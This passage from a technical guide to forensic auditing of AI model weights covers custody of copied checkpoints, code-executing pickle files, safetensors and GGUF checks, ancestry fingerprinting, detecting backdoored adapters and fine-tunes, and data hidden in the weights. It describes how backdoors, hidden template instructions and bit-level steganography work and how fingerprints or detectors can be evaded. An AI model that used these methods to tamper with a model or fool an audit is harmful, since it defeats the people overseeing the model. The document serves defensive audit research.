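Developers' own security standards can also conflict with an audit. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it described limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access to them. Such measures are meant to prevent transfers like copying 2 TB to an outside drive. A separately booted server may also run none of the developer's security software, so physical measures have to replace it during the audit: disconnected network cables, a locked room and at least one person from each side present throughout. Developers revise their standards, so the contract should list the specific controls, not just name a level.

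The auditor has three main options:

| Option | Added theft risk | What the auditor can do later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights in place and keep no copy | Very low once the session ends | Check whether any weights the developer produces are the same ones | The developer may delete the weights |
| Keep a sealed copy at the developer's site under joint control | Low, because the weights are already at the site | Reopen the copy with the developer's cooperation | Either side can block access |
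| Keep a copy at the auditor's site | High, unless the auditor's security is as good as the developer's | Examine the copy at any time | Theft from the auditor |

Hashing the weights in place is enough when the only question is whether they match a reference, but it establishes their condition only at that moment. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that someone could replace a model's files in the gap between checking the model and using it. That gap is especially wide here because the auditor hands the machine back afterwards. If the contract also requires the developer to preserve the weights, the auditor can request them later and use the hashes to confirm that they are the same.

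A sealed copy is the better choice after an incident, or whenever the analysis will take longer than the developer can spare the machine. The copying program encrypts the weights before they reach the destination drive, using a key that neither side has alone. The auditor contributes a random 256-bit number a, the developer contributes another, b, and the program combines them:

key = a ⊕ b

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the key is 1 where a and b differ and 0 where they are the same. Someone who knows only a learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely. The two sides then put the drive in a numbered tamper-evident bag and lock it in a safe that needs a key from each of them.

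Joint control lets the developer block an investigation by refusing to provide b. The contract can prevent this by requiring the developer to deposit a copy of b with a regulator or another neutral party, who would release it under agreed conditions. The auditor should make a similar arrangement for a, since losing either number makes the copied weights permanently unreadable.

An auditor should hold a copy only if the developer's site is unsuitable, for example because the developer is under suspicion and might destroy the evidence. Even storing an encrypted drive off site requires good physical security, and running the model there would be much riskier because the weights would usually have to be on several networked servers. An auditor that kept models from several developers would become one of the most attractive targets in the industry.

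Ordinary forensic practice increases the risk that the weights will be stolen, because it creates extra copies. SWGDE recommends making a working copy of every verified image and examining only that copy, so that mistakes cannot damage the evidence. If the sealed drive is read-only and the auditor has its hashes, it may be safer to load the weights directly from that drive and recheck the hashes after each session.

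### The custody record and the destruction of the copy

The custody record has to cover more than handovers, because two organisations that may not trust each other share control of the copy. This is how it might look for the example, with invented details:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | Final weights of training run 7, 16-bit, 500 shards, 2 TB, with configuration, tokenizer and template |
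| Source | Snapshot 31 of storage cluster B, with the full path and the server's serial number |
| Method | Hash of the boot disc; name and version of the copying program |
| Hashes | SHA-256 of every file; root for 1 MB blocks; root for tensors |
| Errors | One block unreadable at first, read successfully on the second attempt |
| Storage | Serial number of the destination drive, seal number and safe |
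| Handovers | Both names, date, time, time zone and purpose |
| Uses | Who opened the copy, who supplied a and b, what they ran and which files they took away |
| Destruction | Date, method, witnesses and the copies destroyed |

SWGDE's guidance covers most of these entries up to the handovers, but not the details of shared control. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that researchers have barely addressed custody of AI evidence across organisations. As a simple safeguard, both sides can sign every entry and keep their own copy of the record. If each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, neither side can later change an old entry without the other noticing.

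The contract should set a date for destroying the copy, such as the end of the period in which the developer can dispute the findings. Overwriting a solid-state drive is not reliable because its controller may keep old data in spare blocks that the computer cannot reach. Since only encrypted data was written to this drive, the two sides can instead destroy every copy of a or every copy of b, including any they deposited with others. Destroying both is safer, and shredding the drive as well protects against a forgotten copy of the key.

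They also have to find everything that came from the copy, including working copies, temporary files and analysis results, which can be just as sensitive. For example, if the auditor saved the difference between two checkpoints, anyone who has one of the checkpoints can use that file to reconstruct the other.

Both sides should keep the hashes and the custody record indefinitely. If the developer later disputes a finding and produces the weights, anyone with the record can check whether they are the ones the auditor examined.

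## Opening the checkpoint, and what it does not record

Opening a verified copy of a checkpoint carries a risk, much as mounting an evidence disk can change the disk. Depending on the file format, loading the checkpoint can run a program that someone hid inside it, on the auditor's analysis machine.

### Formats that can run code

Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the objects, and these can import and call almost any function available to Python. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one instruction imports the function that runs operating system commands and another calls it with a command the attacker chose. A 2019 change to Python's documentation, *bpo-37977*, warns that pickle "is not secure" and that users should open only data they trust.

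An auditor has no basis for trusting that a checkpoint is safe to load. Code that runs during loading could change the analysis software, or replace the weights in memory with those of a harmless model. The file's hash would still match the reference, because the file on disk would be unchanged.

Developers who publish their models seem to be moving away from pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The drop is partly because only the earlier sample included old repositories. Frontier developers' internal checkpoints may differ from both samples. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, uses pickle by default. Two other formats, TorchScript and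 HDF5, can also contain executable content, according to *PickleBall*.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that calls only functions on a short approved list, but some legitimate models need other functions. Of 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would reject. Their loader derives the list of functions a model needs from the source code of the library that produced it. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded about 80% of the 252 benign ones.

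Scanners look for dangerous instructions without loading the file. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three of them on artificial files, which they sorted into 70 malicious and 65 benign groups:

| Scanner | Groups with a definite verdict | Malicious groups detected | Benign groups wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 70 | 60 |
| Fickling | 110 of 135 | 60 | 50 |
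| ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 22 | 0 |

ModelScan made no mistakes but reached no verdict on half the groups. The other two tools flagged nearly every benign group they judged, which makes their warnings hard to act on. Lan and colleagues point out that these warnings may still be reasonable, because a harmless file can contain instructions that can run code.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that follows the instructions step by step without carrying out the dangerous ones, then analyses how the file uses each imported function. It detected all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. This is much better, but someone trying to deceive an auditor can test a file on the same scanner first, so the auditor should still treat a pickle file as dangerous after a clean scan.

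### Formats that hold only data

The safetensors format avoids the problem by having no instructions to carry out. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the format's documentation, a file begins with an 8-byte number that gives the length of the header. The header follows, in a plain-text format called JSON, and the rest of the file is the tensors' raw values. This is the header of a small invented file:

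```
{"embed.weight":  {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [100, 16], "data_offsets": [0, 3200]},
 "output.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [16, 100], "data_offsets": [3200, 6400]}}
```

Each entry gives a tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end offsets. "F16" means 16-bit numbers, which take up 2 bytes each. The first tensor has 100 × 16 = 1,600 numbers, so it needs 3,200 bytes, which matches its offsets. The offsets count from the end of the header. If spaces pad this header to 200 bytes, the first weight is 208 bytes into the file, and the file should be 8 + 200 + 6,400 = 6,608 bytes long.

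The same arithmetic works for real models. BOINC AI's *metadata parsing*, a copy of Hugging Face's documentation, shows an entry from GPT-2 for a tensor of 768 numbers at 4 bytes each, or 3,072 bytes. Its offsets, 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, differ by that amount. A program can count a model's parameters by reading only the headers, and in one example on the same page the count is 176 billion. For a 2 TB checkpoint with 500 shards, the auditor would have to read only a tiny part of the data.

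GGUF, the format for compressed models, also has a readable header. According to the specification in Debian's *gguf.md*, every file starts with the letters "GGUF", followed by a version number and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. The metadata comes next, then a description of each tensor, then the tensor values. GGUF gives only the starting position of each tensor, so a reader has to calculate the end from the shape and number type. The metadata can include the tokenizer and chat template, in which case a single hash of the file covers them as well as the weights. Safetensors models usually keep the tokenizer and chat template in separate files.

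Even a file that contains only data can mislead an auditor. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) spent two person-weeks reviewing the safetensors library and reported ten problems, none of high severity, in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. The most serious for an audit was that a file remained valid after someone added data past the last tensor. With the right additions, the file could also be valid in a second format, so two programs could load different models from the same bytes. Programs could also load different weights if a header listed one tensor name twice, because some might use the first entry and others the second.

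The format now forbids both unused space and repeated names. The library, whose source code is on docs.rs, rejects a file unless its last tensor ends exactly where the file does. But Hugging Face warns that other programs may not enforce the rule against repeated names, so the auditor's file-reading program should check for repeated names itself.

### A safe reading procedure

1. Attach the copy as read-only to a machine that has no network connection or stored passwords, and that the auditor can wipe afterwards.
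2. Identify each file by its first bytes, because anyone can change its name. A GGUF file starts with "GGUF". A safetensors file has no signature, but its ninth byte must be an opening brace. Treat every other file as capable of running code.
3. For safetensors and GGUF files, read only the headers and complete the checks in the next part before loading any weights.
4. For pickle files, list the instructions with a disassembler, which prints them without carrying them out. If they look normal, use the restricted loader to load the file on the disposable machine, and save the tensors as safetensors.
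5. Remove any program files from the model's folder, and turn off every option that lets the loading software run them.
6. Hash the copy again at the end.

The fourth step requires a disposable machine because converting a pickle file means loading it. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors project's conversion tool could run malicious code from a PyTorch file. Such code could falsify the converted tensors. A modern PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive that holds the values as raw bytes and uses pickle only to describe them, so the auditor can extract those bytes with an ordinary ZIP program and compare them with the converted tensors.

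The fifth step matters even when the weights are in a safe format. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported in July 2026 on flaws in diffusers, a popular library for loading models. The library is supposed to ask for permission before it runs code from a model's folder, but specially prepared folders could bypass the check. One variant bypassed it entirely when the user loaded a model from a local copy, as an auditor would. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May, but an audit machine with no network connection could easily have an old version.

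### Is the checkpoint complete?

The auditor can use the headers to check that the checkpoint is complete. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes an index file that gives a sharded model's total size and the shard that holds each tensor. The auditor should compare this index with the headers. A tensor in the index but not in its shard suggests a missing or damaged file. A tensor in a shard but not in the index may have been added, and a loading program might ignore it without warning. GGUF has a simpler convention, in which a file name ending in "00003-of-00009" indicates the third of nine shards.

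The total size in bytes doesn't show how many weights a checkpoint holds unless the number types are known. Hugging Face's example lists a total of 28,966,928,384 bytes, which could be 14.5 billion weights at 2 bytes each or 7.2 billion at 4 bytes.

The number of parameters should also match the architecture in the configuration file. For one common design of language model, the count is:

parameters = 2Vd + L(4d² + 3df + 2d) + d

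V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, d is the number of values that represent each token inside the model, L is the number of layers, and f is the width of each layer's feed-forward part. 2Vd is the number of entries in the two tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Each layer has four square matrices for attention, which combines information from different tokens. It also has three feed-forward matrices and two short lists of scaling factors. A final list of d scaling factors follows the last layer.

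If V = 32,000, d = 4,096, L = 32 and f = 11,008, the total is 6,738,415,616 parameters. If the headers added up to 16,777,216 more than that, the auditor should look for one extra 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which would have exactly that many parameters. Frontier models often have more complicated layers, with many alternative feed-forward parts called experts, but the auditor can work out how many tensors to expect and their shapes in the same way.

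After accounting for every tensor, the auditor should look for data elsewhere in the files:

- In a safetensors file, the length field, header and tensors should add up to the exact file size. The header can also contain free text, and the library allows headers of up to 100 MB, so an unusually long one needs reading.
- In a GGUF file, zeros fill the gaps between tensors so that each tensor starts at a multiple of a set number of bytes, normally 32. Any other value in a gap is suspicious. The file itself sets this number and the specification gives no maximum, so a large value could create room for hidden data.
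- Either format can store values such as infinity or "not a number", which working weights should not contain. The safetensors library does not check for them.

These checks can show that the files form a complete model of the expected shape, but a fine-tuned version of the same model would pass all of them. A base model missing its adapter would pass too, because nothing in the base model refers to an adapter. The GGUF specification still lists as unfinished work a way to tie an adapter to its exact base model. The checks also can't detect data hidden in the weights' values.

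### The files that come with the weights

Two copies of the same weights can behave differently if their companion files differ. The configuration file sets details of the calculation, such as how many experts the model uses for each token. Changing that number would alter the output without changing any of the weights.

The tokenizer's vocabulary links each piece of text to a number. If someone swapped the entries for "approve" and "reject", the model would read each word as the other and write "reject" when its calculations favoured "approve". Changing the software that runs the model can also alter its input, without any tampering. Debian's copy of the GGUF specification warns that programs using the vocabulary in a GGUF file may divide text less accurately than the original tokenizer.

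A chat template is a small program, written in the Jinja language, that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. It can add instructions that the user never sees, including some that are added only when a particular word appears. The template is usually short, so the auditor should read all of it. If the developer has reference hashes for the companion files, the auditor should also check the files against them.

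Other settings may not be in the checkpoint's folder. The operator usually chooses the system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model, and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. In Murtuza's study of programs for running models on a personal computer, LM Studio kept these settings in separate files. The final text, after the template was applied, appeared only in a live log, which LM Studio did not save unless the user asked. An auditor of a frontier model should therefore collect the settings from the serving system as well as the files from storage.

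### Two forensic studies of model files

Murtuza tested how much of a conversation an examiner could recover from a disk. He gave LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp the same ten prompts, shut the virtual machines down normally and searched their disk images.

Murtuza recovered every prompt and reply from LM Studio's files, along with their times and the name of the model. Ollama's history file contained every prompt he had typed but no replies, and it does not record prompts sent by other software. For llama.cpp, he recovered the prompts included in the command that started the program, because the operating system's command history had saved them, but none that he typed after the program had started.

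All this evidence came from files other than the weights. The weight files could be used to identify the model, but they held no record of what anyone had asked it. All the models were stored in the same kind of file, and the amount of evidence depended on the program that ran them.

The results are close to a best case for the examiner, because the machines had ordinary settings and nobody tried to hide anything. Murtuza notes that a user can disable Ollama's server log or delete LM Studio's conversations. He also suggests searching a whole disk image for the "GGUF" signature to find models in unexpected folders. Safetensors files are harder to find this way because they have no signature.

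Walker, Baggili and Wang (2024), in *Decoding HDF5*, studied the HDF5 format, which the TensorFlow 2 framework uses to save trained models. They wrote a tool, separate from TensorFlow, that inserted foreign data into these files, and investigated how to detect such insertions. This work led them to develop a forensic tool for TensorFlow's HDF5 files.

Their study treats a model file as a container that can carry something besides the model, which is a particular concern with HDF5. The format organises data into groups and datasets, much like folders and files, and can keep the space left by deleted items. Hugging Face counts about 210,000 lines of code in the HDF5 library, compared with about 400 in its own safetensors library. A simple check of safetensors offsets would find data in the gaps, so an auditor needs less specialised software.

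### What a disk records and weights do not

Disk forensics works largely because computers keep records that their users did not plan to leave. Weights have almost no equivalent:

| Feature | Ordinary disk | Files around the weights | The weights themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | When someone created, changed or opened a file | Dates of each shard, which copying may reset | None |
| Deleted remnants | Old files, until new data overwrites them | Pieces of deleted checkpoints in free space | None |
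| Logs | Logins, programs and errors | Training, access and serving logs | None |
| User attribution | File owners and login accounts | The account or job that wrote the file | None |
| Readable content | Documents, messages and pictures | Configuration, vocabulary, template and sometimes prompts | Numbers that a person cannot interpret by reading them |

The headers add little to the last column. GGUF has optional fields for the model's author, its source, its parent models and the person who compressed it, but no standard field for a date. These fields are useful leads, and a contradiction between them and the developer's account would be worth investigating, but they are weak evidence because whoever writes the file can put any name in them.

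A tensor has no unused space at the end where older data could survive, unlike the last block of a file on a disk. A 4,096 × 4,096 tensor of 2-byte numbers occupies exactly 33,554,432 bytes, and every byte is part of a current weight. When a training step updates the tensor, the new values replace the old ones. The old values may survive elsewhere on the disk, perhaps in an earlier checkpoint or a deleted file.

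A recovered piece of a deleted checkpoint may be hard to identify, because without the header it is a run of numbers with no name, shape or number type. If an earlier audit recorded hashes of a checkpoint's 1 MB blocks, the auditor could search the free space for blocks that match. This works only where a whole block has survived in one piece.

An edit to one weight also leaves the others unchanged. Safetensors and GGUF files do not store a checksum of their values, so a change of 2 bytes would leave the header and file size correct and pass nearly every check described so far. The only sure way to detect it is to compare the file with a reference hash or a trusted copy. Statistical analysis of the weights can sometimes suggest where a model came from or whether someone altered it, but only by inference from patterns in the values.

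A full training checkpoint is a partial exception, because it usually contains the number of training steps so far and the settings for the next step, which give a little information about the model's history. It may also hold both the 2-byte weights and their 4-byte master copy. Rounding the master copy should reproduce the 2-byte weights exactly, so an edit to only one copy would cause a mismatch, though someone who knew this could edit both.

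### Looking does not change the weights

Weights have one advantage over disks as evidence, in that running a model normally leaves its stored weights unchanged. The software reads the weights into memory and calculates with them, but writes nothing back to the stored file. An auditor can therefore load and test a copy repeatedly without altering it, and can prove this by hashing the file before and after.

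The original storage still needs write protection, since reading a file can change its access time and loading software may save temporary files nearby. But these changes affect the evidence around the weights. For the weights themselves, the greater danger is that the auditor receives the wrong file, in which case every test could be accurate but irrelevant to the model being audited. Establishing where the file came from therefore deserves more effort than checking whether the analysis might alter it.

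Some systems do change their weights during use. A recommendation system may keep training on its users' latest choices, and researchers have built language models that update some of their weights while they read. A hash from the day of release would soon stop matching, even if nothing was wrong. The auditor would have to pause the updates or take a snapshot, record the exact time, and obtain the log of updates since the last known version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list chain of custody for AI evidence that keeps changing as an open research problem. If the updates go into a separate adapter, the base model can still have a fixed reference hash, and the auditor needs to take these steps only for the adapter.

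Chatbots that remember their users usually do so by saving notes about each user in a database and adding them to later prompts, rather than by changing the weights. The checkpoint will not contain these notes, so an auditor who wants to know what such a system has recorded about someone should copy the database.

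## What can be learned from the weights without running the model

An auditor with a complete, verified checkpoint can do static analysis, which means computing on the stored weights without running the model. The auditor does not have to guess which input triggers a hidden behaviour, and the model cannot behave differently in response to being tested. Static analysis works best when the auditor has a second model to compare with. Most of the evidence that it works without one comes from networks far smaller than a frontier model.

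### Where a model came from

If a developer describes an unlisted checkpoint as a separate experiment, but the auditor suspects that it was fine-tuned from the model under audit, the auditor can compare the two models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay numerically close to the original's. Two models that started from different random weights do not match in this way, even if they were trained on the same data. Comparing hashes can't reveal the relationship, because any further training changes the hash.

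The simplest way to compare two models is to treat each one's weights as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones. Anyone can defeat this comparison by reordering the neurons in a feed-forward layer and moving their weights with them. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The next step sums the contributions of all the neurons, so the reordered model behaves exactly as before, but its weights no longer line up with the original's.

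Here is a layer with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs. Each row of A holds one neuron's incoming weights, and each column of B holds one neuron's outgoing weights.

```
        original     neurons swapped
A   =    1  2             3  0
         3  0             1  2

B   =    1  0             0  1
         2  1             1  2

BA  =    1  2             1  2
         5  4             5  4
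```

The cosine similarity of the two versions of A is only 6/14, or 0.43, and in a layer with thousands of neurons it would be close to zero. The product BA is the same in both versions, because matrix multiplication also sums over the neurons.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built a measure of ancestry on this product:

1. For each layer, compute M = BA. If the layer has d inputs and d outputs, M is a d × d matrix.
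2. Subtract the average of the diagonal from every diagonal entry: R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I. Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix. In the example, the average is 2.5, so the rows of R are (−1.5, 2) and (5, 1.5). Training tends to give M a distinctive diagonal in every model of this type, so leaving it in would make unrelated models look slightly alike.
3. Match the layers of the two models, compute the cosine similarity of each pair of R matrices, and average the results.

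In tests on small language models with about 30 million parameters, all 21 related pairs, including pruned and compressed copies, scored at least 0.855 on the measure, and the 24 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.004. Among public models, two of three known derivatives of Llama 2 7B scored above 0.99 when compared with it. The third, CodeLlama, had much more additional training and scored 0.336. None of the seven independently trained models of the same shape scored above 0.0004. Shuffling the neurons left the measure's scores unchanged but removed more than 93% of the ordinary cosine similarity between four public models and their derivatives.

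The method works only when both models have the same depth and width, and the score does not show which one came first. It also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new network to imitate an older model's outputs. Distilled copies scored about 0.002, so a developer could copy a model's behaviour this way without being detected. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury also managed to disguise a derivative. Reaching the threshold reduced its performance by 1.5%, and staying reliably below it reduced performance by 12%.

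The threshold comes from independently trained models of the same shape, and a frontier developer may have very few of them. With seven such models, as in the Llama 2 comparison, the lowest false positive rate that can be formally guaranteed is one in eight, however clear the scores look.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way around this shortage that makes use of neuron order. If two models are independent, the actual order of the first model's neurons should match the second model no better than a random order would. The auditor shuffles the first model's neurons T times and counts how many shuffled versions resemble the second model at least as closely as the original does:

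p = (1 + number of such shuffles) / (T + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles does as well as the original order, the exact p-value is 0.01, meaning that independent models would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time. A faster version of the test can give far smaller values. Among 210 pairs of public models, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one whose derivative model was trained on another 750 billion tokens.

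This test fails if someone shuffles a derivative's neurons after training, because the original order then matches no better than a random one. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that first pairs up neurons with similar activity. It works despite shuffling and changes of architecture, and can show which layers of a small model came from a larger one. However, it no longer gives exact p-values, and measuring the activity requires running parts of both models.

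A low score from other methods is not good evidence of independence either. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested two older fingerprints on pruned versions of Llama 2. One showed almost no similarity to the original, and the other's similarity scores stayed below 0.58 in every case.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its feed-forward parts for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of its own. Huawei allegedly used "upcycling", which means copying an ordinary model's feed-forward layers to make the experts and then continuing training.

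The weights of the two models had very similar statistical distributions from layer to layer, in both the attention and feed-forward parts. Two models from the Qwen family differed from each other much more. The paper concluded that such a match was extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation. It said that it had not made the model by further training another company's model, and that its developers had followed the licence terms of the open-source code they used.

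The similarity deserved an explanation but did not prove the accusation, because many different sets of weights can share the same distribution. A few comparisons are not enough to estimate how often independently trained models match this closely by coincidence. Similar training data may also contribute. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that several existing fingerprints largely track how similar two models' training data are, rather than whether one model descends from the other. Zhu and colleagues' second test would provide stronger evidence because it allows for different architectures and they checked it on 141 independent pairs.

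An auditor with access to the developer's storage could also look for the early checkpoints. If Pangu's training began from random weights, the first checkpoints should show it. Outsiders with only the published weights cannot make that check.

### What changed between two versions

An auditor who has a trusted earlier version W₀ of a weight matrix W can subtract W₀ from W to find every edit, however small. Working out what the edit does is harder. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into parts that each respond to one pattern of inputs and produce one pattern of outputs. Each part's singular value measures its strength.

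```
W₀ =  2  1      W =  5  1      W − W₀ =  3  0
      0  3           4  3                4  0
```

This difference has only one part, so its second singular value is 0. The part responds to the input pattern (1, 0), produces the output pattern (0.6, 0.8), and has a strength of 5. Multiplying the output pattern by the strength gives back the first column, (3, 4). If the difference had instead been 3 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, both singular values would have been 3. The largest would then have made up 50% of the total instead of 100%, and no single direction would have stood out.

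That share is useful because installing a simple backdoor means training a model to give one kind of response to one kind of trigger. Training on such a narrow task may concentrate the change in a few directions, while ordinary fine-tuning spreads it more widely.

Adapters are convenient for testing this idea because an adapter is already stored as a difference from its base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, studied LoRA adapters, the most common kind, for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they computed five statistics, including the largest singular value and its share of the total. They then trained a simple classifier for each base model on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier correctly labeled all 100 new adapters it was tested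 on, 50 of each kind.

With only 50 clean adapters per model, however, a detector with an actual false positive rate of almost 6% could still get a perfect score by chance. The test backdoors also used the same two triggers as the training set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

In a much larger study, *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) produced 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters using various base models, training methods and attacks, and trained a neural network to identify the backdoored ones from their weights. The network was 99% accurate for adapters that classify text and 100% accurate for those that generate it. It also detected some kinds of attack that were absent from its training data, and withstood five attempts to evade detection by adding noise or calculated changes to the weights. *Z-PEFT* (2026)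 describes a faster detector that can be trained on many more datasets at once, and reports nearly perfect results on familiar attacks and strong results on new ones.

The signs of a backdoor seem to depend on how it was made. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the overall size of the weight change alone perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' data, the same kind of statistic was one of the weakest, only slightly better than guessing. A detector trained on one group's backdoors may therefore miss another's. A frontier model's main training also changes far more than an adapter does and teaches thousands of behaviours at once, so a planted behaviour might not dominate any weight matrix.

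In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied the decomposition to whole fine-tuned models. They took the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, then ran the models and watched for inputs that produced unusual activity along those directions. In eight of nine groups of backdoored models, the method flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false positives below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger included common words such as "OpenAI".

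They also used the directions to look for undocumented fine-tuning in three public models. For each direction, they found which of a million conversations produced the strongest activity and had GPT-5.1 describe what those conversations had in common. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions involved emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. The pattern held in a separate test on 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, and the other two models in 26% and 6%.

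This method found the directions from the weights alone, but identifying their meaning required running the model on suitable text. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they would miss a backdoor if none of the conversations contained its trigger. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) instead trains a model to describe changes to its own weights in words, which also requires running the model.

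Reliable detection requires the earlier version. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. The earlier version must also be clean, because subtracting it removes any backdoor that both versions contain. The comparison therefore works well after an intrusion, when the developer has a trusted backup, but is poorly suited to detecting behaviour that the developer planted during the original training.

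### Data hidden in the weights

Weights can also carry data unrelated to the model's function. Changing the last bit of a bfloat16 weight alters its value by less than 1%. In a model with a trillion weights, these last bits total 125 GB, which could hold a large collection of stolen documents or a second model with about 62 billion 2-byte weights. Replacing them all would affect the model about as much as storing each weight with one bit fewer, so it might perform almost as well.

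An auditor can extract the last bits of the weights and test them statistically. Ordinary text, pictures and programs have regular patterns that are easy to recognise. Encrypted data is harder to find because it looks like fair coin tosses, with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The last bits of normal weights look similar, but 0 is slightly more frequent than 1 because small weights are more common than large ones.

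Suppose 50.1% of the weights' last bits are 0 in comparable clean models, but 50.0% are in a suspect one. In a random sample of n bits, this share typically varies by about 0.5/√n. With 10,000 bits, the variation is 0.5 percentage points, which hides the 0.1-point difference. With 25 million bits, the variation is 0.01 points, so the difference would be obvious. A frontier model has more than enough weights for this test.

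The test is weak because it relies on a comparison with clean models. Their normal share of 0s depends on the number format, the training software and any conversions, and the auditor may not have a suitable clean model to measure. A small message spread across a trillion weights would barely change the totals. If the auditor tests 1,000 tensors separately with a 1% false positive rate, about ten will look suspicious by chance. Someone who knows the test can also choose data that passes it. An unusual result therefore justifies an investigation, but a normal one is weak evidence that the weights contain no hidden message. Detecting an encrypted message would not reveal its content.

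Comparing exact values is more reliable where possible. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would reveal any replaced bits, and comparing them with the master copy in a full training checkpoint might too. If someone might smuggle data out in a model file, the developer can randomise the last bits of the weights in any copy that leaves the site. This destroys data hidden in those bits without anyone having to detect it, but doesn't remove data hidden elsewhere. It also changes every hash, so nobody should do it to the evidence copy.

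### Reading what a network does

Comparing two models can show that something changed, but ideally an auditor could learn what a single model does from its weights alone. Researchers have recently started using language models for this.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny networks. Each network had one layer and about 2,000 weights, and sorted short sequences of symbols into ten classes. The researchers first checked whether the language model could use the weights at all by asking it to predict a network's output. When it had to calculate the whole feed-forward part in one step, its accuracy stuck at 45%, which is what a method that ignored the feed-forward weights would have scored. When ordinary code handled the steps between matrix multiplications, accuracy reached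 99%.

They then trained a version to diagnose problems, using about 4,400 networks without backdoors. These networks were either normal or had harmless faults, such as dead neurons or unusually large weights. The trained model, called a weight oracle, answered 13 questions about each new network, such as whether one pathway dominated the others, and the answers produced a suspicion score.

The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The oracle averaged 0.93 on 50 clean networks and 50 with a standard backdoor, and scored 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. The table compares the oracle with a statistical formula designed for the standard backdoor.

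| Kind of backdoor | Statistical formula | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to evade statistical detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in a position that bypasses the usual pathway | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Much weaker training signal | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The formula was slightly better than the oracle on the attack it was designed for but useless on two others, while the oracle was reasonably good on all four. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would be better off with the oracle.

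The oracle's error rate is still too high for routine use. At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 100 out of 10,000 networks had a backdoor, it would catch 94 of them and wrongly flag 1,980 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct.

General-purpose models can interpret some weights without special training. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes an MIT experiment in which researchers gave GPT-6 Astra only the middle layers of three language models with 7.2 million parameters each. In both attempts for each model, it correctly identified which had learned Python, which English and which Japanese in Roman letters.

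In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) carried out a more realistic audit. They trained small networks to check radiotherapy planning requests against four safety rules and planted flaws in some of them through the training data. In most of the flawed networks, one rule did not work by itself or a dose threshold was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. Three networks had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of tumour target volumes in which they approved requests they should have sent to a specialist. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights but no data, and it could not run code.

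In the main test, it found the flaw in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, each with 433 parameters. These included all 15 with a broken rule or shifted threshold, but only one of the three with a trigger. It repaired all 16 by changing a median of three parameters, although some repairs used such large weights that they failed when the network ran in a 16-bit format.

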